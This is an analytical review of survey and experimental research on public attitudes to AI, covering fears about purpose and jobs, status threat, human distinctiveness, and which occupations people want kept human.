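People rarely mention losing their purpose when asked to name their own fears about AI. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants wrote down their fears and hopes before they saw anyone else's. The most common fear was reduced employment, with 144 mentions, followed by irresponsible use of AI (66), misinformation (55), AI becoming uncontrollable (49) and a decline in inventive thinking (42). The paper lists 12 fears in all, and neither lost purpose nor obsolescence is among them.

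The list included only themes that at least ten participants raised, so up to nine people could have written about losing their purpose without it appearing there. The researchers also said the employment theme covered fears that AI would make many roles obsolete, so some participants may have been thinking about more than their wages.

In June 2025, Pew surveyed a much better sample, 5,023 adults from its probability panel, and asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) found that the most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. Concerns about accurate information followed at 18%, and about controlling AI at 17%. Job loss was not among the four main reasons Pew described, perhaps because Pew asked about society and people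 think of job loss as a personal misfortune.

Most responses in the erosion category seem to be about skills, for example that people will become lazy or less able to think critically. Some come closer to the subject of purpose. One woman in her thirties wrote that meeting hardships and overcoming them "is essential to forming our character". She could lose the chance to do this even if she were well paid and safe.

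Pew's survey also gives a rough idea of how much prompting raises reported concern. Among people who saw high risks, 27% raised the erosion of abilities or connections on their own, which is about 15% of all adults. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 51% were extremely or very concerned when asked directly whether AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. The two questions don't match exactly, and only people who saw high risks were asked the open one, but the gap is large. If prompting has a similar effect on concern about purpose, a poll could easily find that half the public shares a worry that few would have mentioned unprompted.

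Spoken answers followed the same pattern as Moreira and colleagues' written ones. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded themselves describing their feelings about AI. The most common worries were weak regulation, job loss and misinformation. When another question quoted an AI executive's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, people talked about their own work, households and economic stability.

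One large open-ended study found some concern about meaning. In December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, and Claude sorted their concerns into categories. The most common were unreliable answers (27%) and jobs and the economy (22%). "Meaning & Creativity" ranked ninth at 11.7%, according to the summary in AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*. The participants were volunteers who already used a chatbot. The category also includes worries about creativity, so the share worried about meaning alone was presumably lower.

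In the same study, an American who was not working recalled how cars had replaced horses on city streets and added, "Now people are afraid that they're the horses." The remark plainly describes a fear of obsolescence, but Anthropic used it to illustrate a different category, jobs and the economy.

Prompted and open-ended answers may differ because few people think about purpose until a pollster brings it up. People may also feel the loss of purpose but call it "jobs", as the person who thought of horses may have done. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The open-ended studies show that most Americans don't go around worrying about their purpose, but not how much of the worry about jobs is about no longer being needed.

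### What people lose along with a job

People could also be wrong about how losing their usefulness would affect them. Nobody has lived through human obsolescence, so the nearest evidence comes from people who came into money, lost their jobs or retired.

Researchers have long used versions of the "lottery question", which asks workers whether they would keep working if they no longer needed the pay. In 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of 401 employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough to live comfortably. The General Social Survey has asked American workers a similar question since the 1970s, and usually about 70% say they would continue. Jacobs reported in 2026 that a majority would leave their current role for an income equal to their salary. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results, because people can want to work without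 wanting to stay in their current job.

Real lottery winners are a better test, because chance decides who gets the money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners cut back only a little, earning about $1,100 less a year for every $100,000 they won. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) found a drop roughly twice as large among American winners. But most prizes are too small to live on for life, so many winners still needed their wages.

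Research on unemployment provides stronger evidence that people get more from work than pay. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 studies comparing people with and without jobs, and found psychological problems in 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed. Poor mental health can lead people to lose their jobs, which could explain this difference, but studies that followed people over time suggested that unemployment also harms mental health.

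Lost income explains only part of the harm unemployment does. In 1998, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used data that tracked German men through the 1980s to compare each man's satisfaction with life when he had a job and when he didn't. Satisfaction fell during unemployment by much more than the lost income could explain.

The clearest test of whether work benefits people beyond the income it provides is an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) in refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same value in cash without working, or neither. Work improved well-being substantially more than cash alone did, and 66% of those given jobs were willing to continue for a time without pay. However, the refugees had very little else to do, so people in rich countries with more ways to spend their time might benefit less from a job.

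None of this evidence shows that people specifically miss being needed. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied an Austrian village after its factory closed in the Depression, argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. Shared purpose and status are closely tied to being needed, but a choir or an evening class could provide the other three even if machines did all the work. Most of the studies measure these benefits together, so they probably overstate the value of usefulness on its own.

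### Finding purpose elsewhere

Optimists reply that people adapt and find purpose outside work. Evidence from retirement supports this view. Using German panel data, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with life when they retired, even though they were still out of work. People who retired from a job showed little change on average. The researchers' explanation was that nobody expects a retired person to have a job.

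Andrew Clark's 2003 study of British households fits this explanation. Unemployment hurt people less when others around them, such as their partner or people in their region, were also out of work. If much of the pain comes from falling short of what everyone else does, it could fade in a society where hardly anyone worked. But in Jahoda's village, where almost every family had lost its work, she and her colleagues found apathy rather than relief, and people borrowed fewer library books even though they had more time to read. The villagers were also desperately poor, though, and people in a well-run automated economy would not have to be.

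Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years and found that, on average, people who had been unemployed did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction with life, even after finding another job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found in British data that up to eight hours of paid work a week was enough to provide the mental-health benefits of employment, and longer hours added little. If AI left some work for humans, sharing it out could protect many people's mental health.

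AI users provide some early but weak evidence. Anthropic (2026) linked survey responses to usage data and found that the people who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their work, including its meaning, even though they expected AI to take on more of their tasks. These users chose to hand over their tasks, so their optimism may not extend to workers who are laid off.

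People are less sure that AI could help them find a purpose. In March 2026, Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026) reported that 45% of 1,000 adults disagreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own, while 22% agreed and 33% were neutral.

Retirement remains the best argument that people can adapt to life without paid work, but most retired people are not obsolete. They pick up grandchildren from school, drive neighbors to the hospital, or volunteer at food banks. If machines did those things better too, retired people would lose much of what may now make retirement bearable, and no study has followed a population in that position.

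## Status and the sense of being special as humans

AI could lower a person's standing among other people, for instance by letting anyone produce work that once took a trained translator. This would be a status threat, a sense that one's own standing, or that of one's group, is falling relative to others. AI could also lower the standing of humans as a kind by matching abilities that people thought only humans had, which would weaken human distinctiveness, the belief that humans have valued qualities that machines lack. A translator who doesn't care whether humans are special may still mind that her clients have stopped admiring her, while her neighbor, whose job is secure, may be troubled that a machine can write a good poem. People could have either concern even if they had plenty to do.

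### Why getting richer doesn't restore rank

In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall (2017) define subjective social status as the respect or esteem that people believe society gives them. They measure it by asking survey respondents to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder. Because status is a rank order, they liken it to a positional good, which loses value for its owner when many others acquire it.

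If AI doubled everyone's income, Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, could buy twice as much, but his rank would not change. If self-driving trucks then took his job while the plumber next door kept hers, equal checks for both would make him richer but leave him further below her than before. A larger check for displaced drivers could close the income gap, but it might not close the gap in respect, which also depends on what a society admires. Gidron and Hall argue that working men used to be respected for working hard, but that rich countries now prize high skill and enterprise. If AI makes skill less valuable, the people who now have high status because of their skill could be the next to lose that status.

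People can lose rank without getting poorer, for example when their pay rises more slowly than everyone else's. *Who is left behind* separates this loss from worsening finances by measuring how people rank by income, and links it to votes for the populist radical right. Gidron and Hall found a similar pattern with the ladder question among voters in 15 countries in 2009. The predicted chance of voting for a populist-right party was about 6% at medium-high status and about 11% at medium-low status, with occupation, education, income and employment held constant. They also found that the relative status of men without a college education fell in 10 of 12 countries between about 1990 and 2014. They caution that associations like these can't establish causation.

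Surveys that follow the same people over time give somewhat better evidence. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) used such surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study workers in routine jobs, which automation affects most. In an earlier version, Kurer reported that fear of social decline, rather than actual hardship, drove support for conservative and right-wing populist parties. This support faded once people left their routine jobs, whether for something better or something worse. Losing a routine job led people to make economic demands instead.

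Status threat seems to weigh most on people who still have something to lose. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* describes the far right's core supporters in the same way. Many American workers are now in a similar position, since they have jobs but keep hearing that AI may take them. Some could lose a lot of status without becoming poor. Kurer and Van Staalduinen's *Disappointed Expectations* (2022) calls the gap between the status people expected in childhood and what they achieved as adults "status discordance". A trained lawyer who ends up checking contracts written by a machine might earn a decent salary but still fall far short of the status they expected.

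These studies measured votes and political attitudes, not views on AI, and people who feel they are losing rank may not blame machines. In Gidron and Hall's 2013 data, people lower on the ladder were more likely to say that immigrants take jobs and that their country should limit imports. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were 22 points less likely than Democrats to say AI is developing too fast. We might expect the opposite from a party led by Trump if status threat made people both vote for the populist right and want slower AI. However, Trump's enthusiasm for speed could be hiding a link, and party is a poor stand-in for status.

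### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Experiments suggest that people find it less humiliating to lose out to a machine than to another person, although they should find losing to a machine humiliating if status explains the wish for slower AI. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a firm that was replacing staff with either new employees or robots. Some participants imagined being an observer, and others imagined being an employee about to lose their job. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of the observers preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

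The same reversal appeared when the researchers measured how sad, angry or frustrated people felt. The project comprised 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). Participants who had recently become unemployed showed the same effects.

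Granulo and colleagues traced the reversal to two opposing reactions. People saw replacement by a robot as less of a threat to their self-worth but more of a threat to their economic future. We mostly judge ourselves against other people, so being replaced by a better employee suggests that we weren't very good at the job, while few people are ashamed of being slower than a machine. But a person can hope to catch up with a human rival, whereas people realize that a robot's advantage may be permanent, as Rotterdam School of Management explained. When people considered losing their own jobs, the threat to self-worth outweighed the economic worry, according to Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019). Observers' own self-worth is not at stake, so they can think about the workers' prospects.

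This fits poorly with the idea that personal status drives opposition to AI. On this evidence, a worker who objected more to automation than to being replaced by cheaper staff would probably be thinking about income. Fuchs suggested that employee representatives might resist job losses from automation less strongly than those from outsourcing.

However, the experiments compared two ways of losing a job, and a person could prefer being replaced by a robot to being replaced by another person and still feel diminished. They measured preferences and emotions about replacement, not whether anyone wanted slower development. AI has also become much more humanlike since 2019. *Status, identity, and territoriality* (2026) proposes that people defend their territory more strongly against humans than against AI, especially when the AI seems less intelligent or less humanlike. If that is right, losing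 a job to AI may hurt people's pride more as the systems become more like human colleagues.

The observers' answers may be more useful for interpreting opinion polls. A question about whether AI is developing too fast prompts people to think about the whole country, including jobs that aren't theirs, and most participants objected to robots when considering other people's jobs. People might therefore oppose automation more when they think about the country than their feelings about their own jobs would suggest. This is a guess, since a respondent who fears for their own job can give the same answer.

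### Robots as a threat to human identity

Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's jobs, resources or safety, from identity threats, which endanger whatever makes the group distinct. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) applied this distinction to robots. Unlike most experiments on human distinctiveness, this one also measured support for robotics research.

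The researchers recruited 331 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and showed them a mock documentary of about four minutes. The documentary included an interview with one of two robots. The Geminoid HI-2 is an android with hair and skin, made to look like its engineer, while NAO has a human shape but is easy to tell from a person. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that robots could do these things. The researchers dropped 20 people who didn't finish the study or finished too quickly to have watched the video, which left 311.

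Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that advances in robotics "are threatening to human uniqueness". They also rated their support for a US government robotics program and for spending tax money on robotics research.

| Robot and claim | Identity threat (1–7) | Realistic threat (1–7) | Support for research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.56 | 4.88 | 5.12 |
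| Android, no comparison | 3.87 | 4.33 | 5.94 |
| NAO, outperforms humans | 3.65 | 4.25 | 5.85 |
| NAO, no comparison | 3.74 | 4.49 | 5.21 |

Hearing that robots were superior made people feel more threatened only if they had seen the android. Among those people, the claim raised identity threat by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered support for research by about 0.3. Among people who saw NAO, neither kind of threat changed reliably, and support rose by an amount that could be due to chance. Averaged across the two robots, the claim made almost no difference to support. Because the study used only one robot of each kind, the android's effect could also come from something other than its human appearance, such as people finding it repulsive.

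Both threats went with lower support for research. The correlation was −0.45 for realistic threat and −0.30 for identity threat, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But people who felt one threat tended to feel the other (a correlation of 0.65), so identity threat might predict opposition only because it accompanies fear for jobs and safety. A partial correlation gives a rough check. It estimates the relationship between *x* and *y* among people with the same level of *z*:

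(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²))

When we use the published figures to hold realistic threat constant, the correlation between identity threat and support for research shrinks to about −0.01. The correlation between realistic threat and support, holding identity threat constant, is still about −0.35. In this sample, worry about human uniqueness therefore predicted almost no opposition to research beyond what fear for jobs, resources and safety already predicted. This calculation would hide a real effect if feeling less special makes people more afraid of robots.

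A second experiment from the same group found a larger role for identity. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans videos of robots that supposedly either were autonomous and could disregard human commands or could only follow them. Viewers of the autonomous robots felt more realistic threat and more identity threat, had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Statistically, both threats helped account for the added opposition, though realistic threat was often stronger. A robot that can ignore orders is also an obvious safety risk, so viewers had a reason to oppose the research even if they did not care about human uniqueness.

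*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four more recent experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about a fictional office assistant named Corion. In three of them, with 2,446 participants, some people read that Corion set its own goals and switched itself on, while others read that it could do neither. Those who read about the autonomous version saw AI as more harmful in all three experiments, but they were no more supportive of banning advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient (able to sense and feel) raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in a third.

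The apparent failure to reproduce the 2017 result comes from a weak test. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy raised perceived harm by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58, so even if that correlation were entirely due to perceived harm increasing support, we would expect autonomy to raise support by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.1. The harm questions also combined realistic and identity threats, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge, so even a clearer result would not have shown which one mattered.

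### Redefining what makes people special

Other experiments on human distinctiveness didn't measure support for research or restrictions, so they can't show how fast people want AI to develop. They do show that people who feel less special can respond in other ways.

One response is to change the definition of a human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. They noticed that people often seemed defensive and kept turning the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do.

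Santoro and Monin listed 20 human traits. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public divided the traits in much the same way. The researchers then had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and asked how essential each trait was to being human. People who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than people who had read about trees did.

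Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and found it in four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. Participants didn't rate logic or language as any less essential, which surprised the researchers. But *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a 2025 paper with three experiments and 920 participants, found that people considered agency, the capacity to think and act, less important to being human when they saw robots as having it.

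Either adjustment lets people keep believing that humans are special without any change to AI, so people who make it may feel less need for a slowdown. It could also have the opposite effect, because someone who has come to see humor and love as the core of being human may be more upset when a chatbot tells a good joke or seems affectionate. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made such behavior familiar, and they wondered whether people would get used to AI's advances.

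*Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which people who saw human-AI relations as zero-sum felt a greater threat to human identity and responded by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when the AI was superior and weaker when the task was dangerous, which suggests that people mind being outdone less at work they would rather avoid. The outcome was aversion to adopting AI, but people can refuse to use AI without wanting its development slowed.

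*God or the machine* (2026) found that more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI, measured by anxiety about AI and perceptions of it as a threat, in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and a separate sample of 411 religious Americans. We might have expected religion to make people calmer about AI, because religious people may not think human specialness depends on ability. Someone who believes that God made humans in his image could watch a machine outperform humans at everything and still think humans have a higher standing. But religious people might also object to AI for reasons that have little to do with being outperformed, such as thinking that its developers are playing God.

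Feeling threatened by machines may also change how people want to relate to one another. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China, with 270, 400 and 458 participants. People who read that robots might take over human jobs felt less in control of their lives, and those who felt less in control more strongly preferred clear social hierarchies. In the third experiment, seeing capable robots had no such effect on people who had read that society had robust laws for dealing with AI. By contrast, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* cites research in which the threat of automation made people feel more united as humans and less prejudiced against other groups. None of this research measured attitudes toward the pace of AI, but if good laws are enough to calm people, some people who feel threatened may want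 better regulation more than slower progress.

### The chess comparison

People still play chess even though no human can beat the best programs, so an optimist could conclude that people will also get used to machines that are better at everything else.

Some of the experiments support the optimist. Yogeeswaran and colleagues' robots supposedly outperformed humans at chess and other skills, but this troubled viewers only when the robot looked like a person. Granulo and colleagues found that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, which also helps explain why chess players keep their pride. Chess ratings rank players against one another, and tournaments forbid help from computers, so the machines' superiority leaves the human rankings intact. It may also help that a chess program is so unlike a person. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that AI with social and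 emotional abilities led people to see human employees as less human and treat them worse, but this effect weakened when the AI had abilities no human could have.

Chess fans pay to watch people compete and don't need the moves, but a client who wants a contract translated needs the translation. Translators can't protect their standing by excluding machines unless their clients agree or the law requires it. The comparison with chess works well for sport and live performance, and perhaps for handmade goods, but poorly for most paid work.

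Someone outclassed at chess can also take pride in something else, much as Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on humor and love. If AI did nearly everything better, people would have fewer abilities to take pride in. They could still value being someone's friend or parent, which doesn't require being the best at anything. It is hard to tell from chess whether that would be enough for people who now get their standing from a skill, because few people play chess for a living.

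Not all Go professionals adapted happily to AI. Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most professionals kept playing and now train with the programs. If most people's discomfort with AI fades in the same way, that discomfort is a better argument for a slower transition than for a permanent halt.

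Chess players also lost only their position as the best at the game. The programs that beat them do not control where they live, whether they get loans or how courts treat them.

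## Jobs people want kept human even when AI does them better

As with chess, many people want certain jobs, such as priest or nanny, to stay human even if machines could do them better. Researchers can look for a relevance preference by telling respondents that a machine does such a job better and counting who still wants a person. Anyone who objected only because the machine made mistakes should no longer object.

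### 940 occupations, each rated twice

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations after reading a standard description of each from a US occupational database. Participants said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should fully automate those tasks. They then answered the same questions about a hypothetical AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

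Most raters supported automation with current AI in 30.0% of the occupations. With better and cheaper AI, that share rose to 58.3%. These are shares of occupations, not of workers, so a trade with a few hundred members counts as much as truck driving. An occupation also counts as acceptable to automate even if 45% of its raters objected.

Friis and Riley call opposition performance-based if it fades as AI improves. They use "principled resistance" for rejecting AI in a role even when it is described as better and cheaper than a person. They also measured moral objections directly, using seven statements, for example that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" however good AI gets, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each job. They classed automating a job as morally repugnant if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely above the midpoint of 4, permissible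 if it lay entirely below 4, and ambivalent otherwise.

About 12% of occupations, or roughly 110, were in the repugnant group. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among them, and Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* adds artists, athletes and funeral directors. Many of these jobs involve care, emotional labor or spiritual leadership. Raters were much more accepting of automation for clerks, data entry keyers and transportation planners.

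The two kinds of resistance don't explain all the opposition to automation. About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for it even if AI were better and cheaper, but only 12% were classed as repugnant to automate. Raters showed no clear moral objection to automating the other 30% or so that lacked support. Some raters may have been thinking about the people who would lose their jobs, though the questions didn't mention them.

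The list of individual occupations is also less certain than the totals. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the margin of error for an evenly divided job is about 20 points. Errors of this size tend to pull figures like 30% and 58% toward 50%, so the true rise may be larger. More raters would have narrowed the confidence intervals and moved some of the ambivalent jobs into one of the other groups.

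The imagined AI was both better and much cheaper, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed to the rise. Participants also answered almost the same question twice, which may have led them to think their answer ought to change.

For some jobs, it is hard to say what better performance would mean. A Catholic who believes that only an ordained man can give absolution can't imagine a machine that outperforms a priest at it. He would reject the premise of the question, and Friis and Riley would record his answer as principled resistance. The same may be true of parents who think a nanny's main task is to be fond of the child.

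People also distinguish between tasks within a job, which surveys of whole occupations cannot show. Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One academic was happy to get the key points for a lecture from AI but would not let it write the whole lecture, explaining, "That wouldn't be my contribution".

### A proven machine and a second opinion

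In a March 2026 telephone poll, Quinnipiac University asked a random sample of 1,397 adults to suppose "it were proven" that an AI tool was "more accurate than a human in reading medical scans". In that case, 81% preferred to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the result as a sign of distrust. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. But the combination, which 81% chose, also made sense for someone who fully believed the claim. If AI and a radiologist make different mistakes, the two together could be more accurate than either alone, and the question didn't rule this out.

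Only the 14% who chose a human alone turned down better accuracy, and some of them may have doubted the improvement. Among people in households with incomes under $50,000, 20% chose a human alone, at least twice the share in any richer group. People in these households were also the most likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in health care, which suggests that many chose the radiologist because they doubted the technology rather than because they valued having a human.

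*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023) found that 52.9% of Americans chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic when they had to pick one. Randomly selected participants read that their own doctor said studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing AI by 48%, or by about ten percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Roughly half of those who read the claim still chose the human.

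People also act on their preference for humans when they have something to gain. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. Enrollment was 40% when a human clinician would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both groups saw the same information about accuracy.

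The most explicit trade-off between quality and human contact was put to patients having consent consultations before surgery. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* asked them to choose between AI with much better information but no contact with a physician, and a physician with worse information. On average they preferred the physician, including those who had just used a chatbot in the consultation. However, the choice was only about the quality of the information they received and did not involve a worse operation.

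Even the combination may be less popular than Quinnipiac's 81% suggests. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic than the same doctor with no mention of AI. They were also less willing to make an appointment with the doctor who used AI, even if it was only for administration. But unlike Quinnipiac's respondents, they were not assured that the AI was accurate.

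### The same picture with a different label

In art, researchers can hold performance fixed, rather than ask people to assume it, by showing everyone the same picture and changing only what they say about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews these experiments. People like a painting less, and find it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when they think a machine rather than a person made it. One experiment found this even though participants said they couldn't tell the two kinds of work apart.

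In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to name their favorite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involved. Just over 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, though this probably overstates how many would actually do so, since the question was hypothetical.

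Buyers also need to know which work is human, and they often don't. Chen and colleagues analyzed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether people or AI had made 50 pictures. The median reader got 60% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Readers also named a favorite picture. Of those who judged their own favorite, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. Among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47% of favorites were AI-generated. A preference for human art will therefore protect artists only where buyers can rely on labels that say whether a work is human-made.

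It might not protect many artists even then. When Béchard and Kreiman asked whether people who make art with AI are artists, 31% said no, 13% said yes, and 42% said yes if they give the AI significant guidance. A film with one human director and no human actors, composers or camera crew might satisfy that last group, even though nearly everyone who now works on films would be out of a job.

### Four reasons to want a person

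People may want a human in a role for several reasons, and what would change their minds depends on the reason.

| Reason for wanting a human | What should make AI acceptable, with its performance unchanged |
|---|---|
| Doubt that AI is really better | Seeing it outperform people |
| Wanting someone accountable | A named person who answers for its mistakes |
| Valuing human contact | A person who explains its decision and stays to talk |
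| Valuing the worker's role | A new role for the worker that is just as needed and respected |

A researcher could vary these conditions at random and see which ones affect people's preferences. Most existing studies vary only one or two, or several together. The surgical patients' choice, for instance, combined contact with having a doctor who could answer for the advice.

People's doubts about AI are hard to remove just by telling them it is better. Even a patient who accepts that AI is more accurate on average may doubt that it would be more accurate for her. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* explains that Longoni and colleagues called this worry "uniqueness neglect", because people think algorithms can't take account of what is unusual about their own case. Researchers can at least ask about belief and preference separately. In an experiment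 on how people describe AI, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether they would prefer AI to humans in those roles. General doubts about AI's ability can't easily explain why someone would say yes to the first question and no to the second.

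Some evidence suggests that doubt about AI isn't the only reason people prefer humans. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2023) reports that people strongly preferred human professionals to make medical decisions, even though they expected humans to be more culturally biased than AI. They were also more comfortable with a human than an AI reading their medical records, even "100 years from now", when most of them presumably expected AI to be better.

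Accountability comes up in interviews with patients. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted to be able to identify a human decision-maker, and accepted AI that assisted a doctor without replacing the doctor's judgment. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a conjoint experiment with 3,000 Americans that separately varied the AI's performance, its governance and the clinician's oversight. This design can show whether people want oversight even when performance is the same. But if people would be just as satisfied with a company's promise to pay for mistakes, they want protection rather than a human role.

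In the experiment with the AI clinic, participants' odds of choosing the clinic rose by 27% when they read that its staff would spend 45 minutes listening to them. If enough patients insist on talking to a person, for whatever reason, nurses aren't obsolete, however well a machine could do the rest of their work.

The worker's role is the least studied of the four. Friis and Riley didn't tell participants what would happen to the displaced priest, and Quinnipiac didn't mention the radiologist's career. The closest evidence comes from studies of people's own tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues gave 289 American AI users descriptions of tasks from work and daily life that an AI agent could take over. People who thought automation would make a task less fulfilling for them were less willing to hand it over, with trust in the AI and expected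 savings held constant. According to *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers favored automating 46.1% of the tasks studied, but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. People evidently want to keep work they enjoy, but it is less clear whether they would protect other people's work for the same reason.

Researchers could test why people object to AI priests by asking about a parish that has looked for a priest for ten years without finding one. AI would displace nobody there, so people who object only because priests would lose work should accept it. People who want human contact, or who think a machine can't hold the office, should still object.

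Agreement with a blanket moral statement doesn't show whether someone objects on principle or because of expected outcomes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking whether people agreed, for example, that using them is morally unacceptable. A respondent who agrees may still change her mind on learning that the weapons kill fewer bystanders. The study acknowledges that detecting opposition that depends on outcomes would take questions that vary the weapons' performance or the harm to civilians.

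### Accepting the parts and rejecting the whole

Friis and Riley's respondents would accept automation in most occupations once AI was better and cheaper. Yet in a forced-choice question from Elon University, most people picked the pessimistic statement about AI replacing humans in most tasks. This tension already appeared in a 2017 Pew survey, summarized in the Benton Institute's *Automation in Everyday Life*, in which 72% of adults were worried about a future where machines do many human jobs and 33% were enthusiastic.

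These views need not conflict. When someone approves of automating one job, she can assume all the others will still exist. If trucks drive themselves, Ron Theusch can look for work in a warehouse or become a school bus driver, but he has no job to move to if machines do that work too. A survey that covers jobs one at a time leaves out that possibility.

Counting majorities can also make a population look more willing to automate jobs than any of its members are. If Ana wants only teaching kept human, Ben only nursing and Carla only judging, each job has two votes out of three for automation. A survey of the three would report majority support for automating all three jobs, a result each of them would object to. Similarly, if everyone wanted to protect 40% of occupations but disagreed about which, every occupation could have 60% support for automation. To rule this out, we would need to know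 how many jobs each person wants to protect, not just how many people support automating each job.

People may also think as customers when they consider someone else's job, and as workers when they consider the whole economy. Cheaper data entry appeals to someone who doesn't do it for a living. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. When the question was about their own work, 80% of respondents were unwilling to have a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

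The comparison also depends on how capable people imagine the AI to be. With AI at its current ability, most raters supported automation in fewer than a third of occupations. A person who wants companies to wait until AI is good enough can consistently say that it is moving too fast today and that it should eventually take over most jobs. Her objection to automation would weaken as AI became more capable.

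No published study seems to have asked the same people both questions. A pollster could let respondents choose which jobs to automate, show them the economy their choices would produce, and ask whether they would want to live in it.

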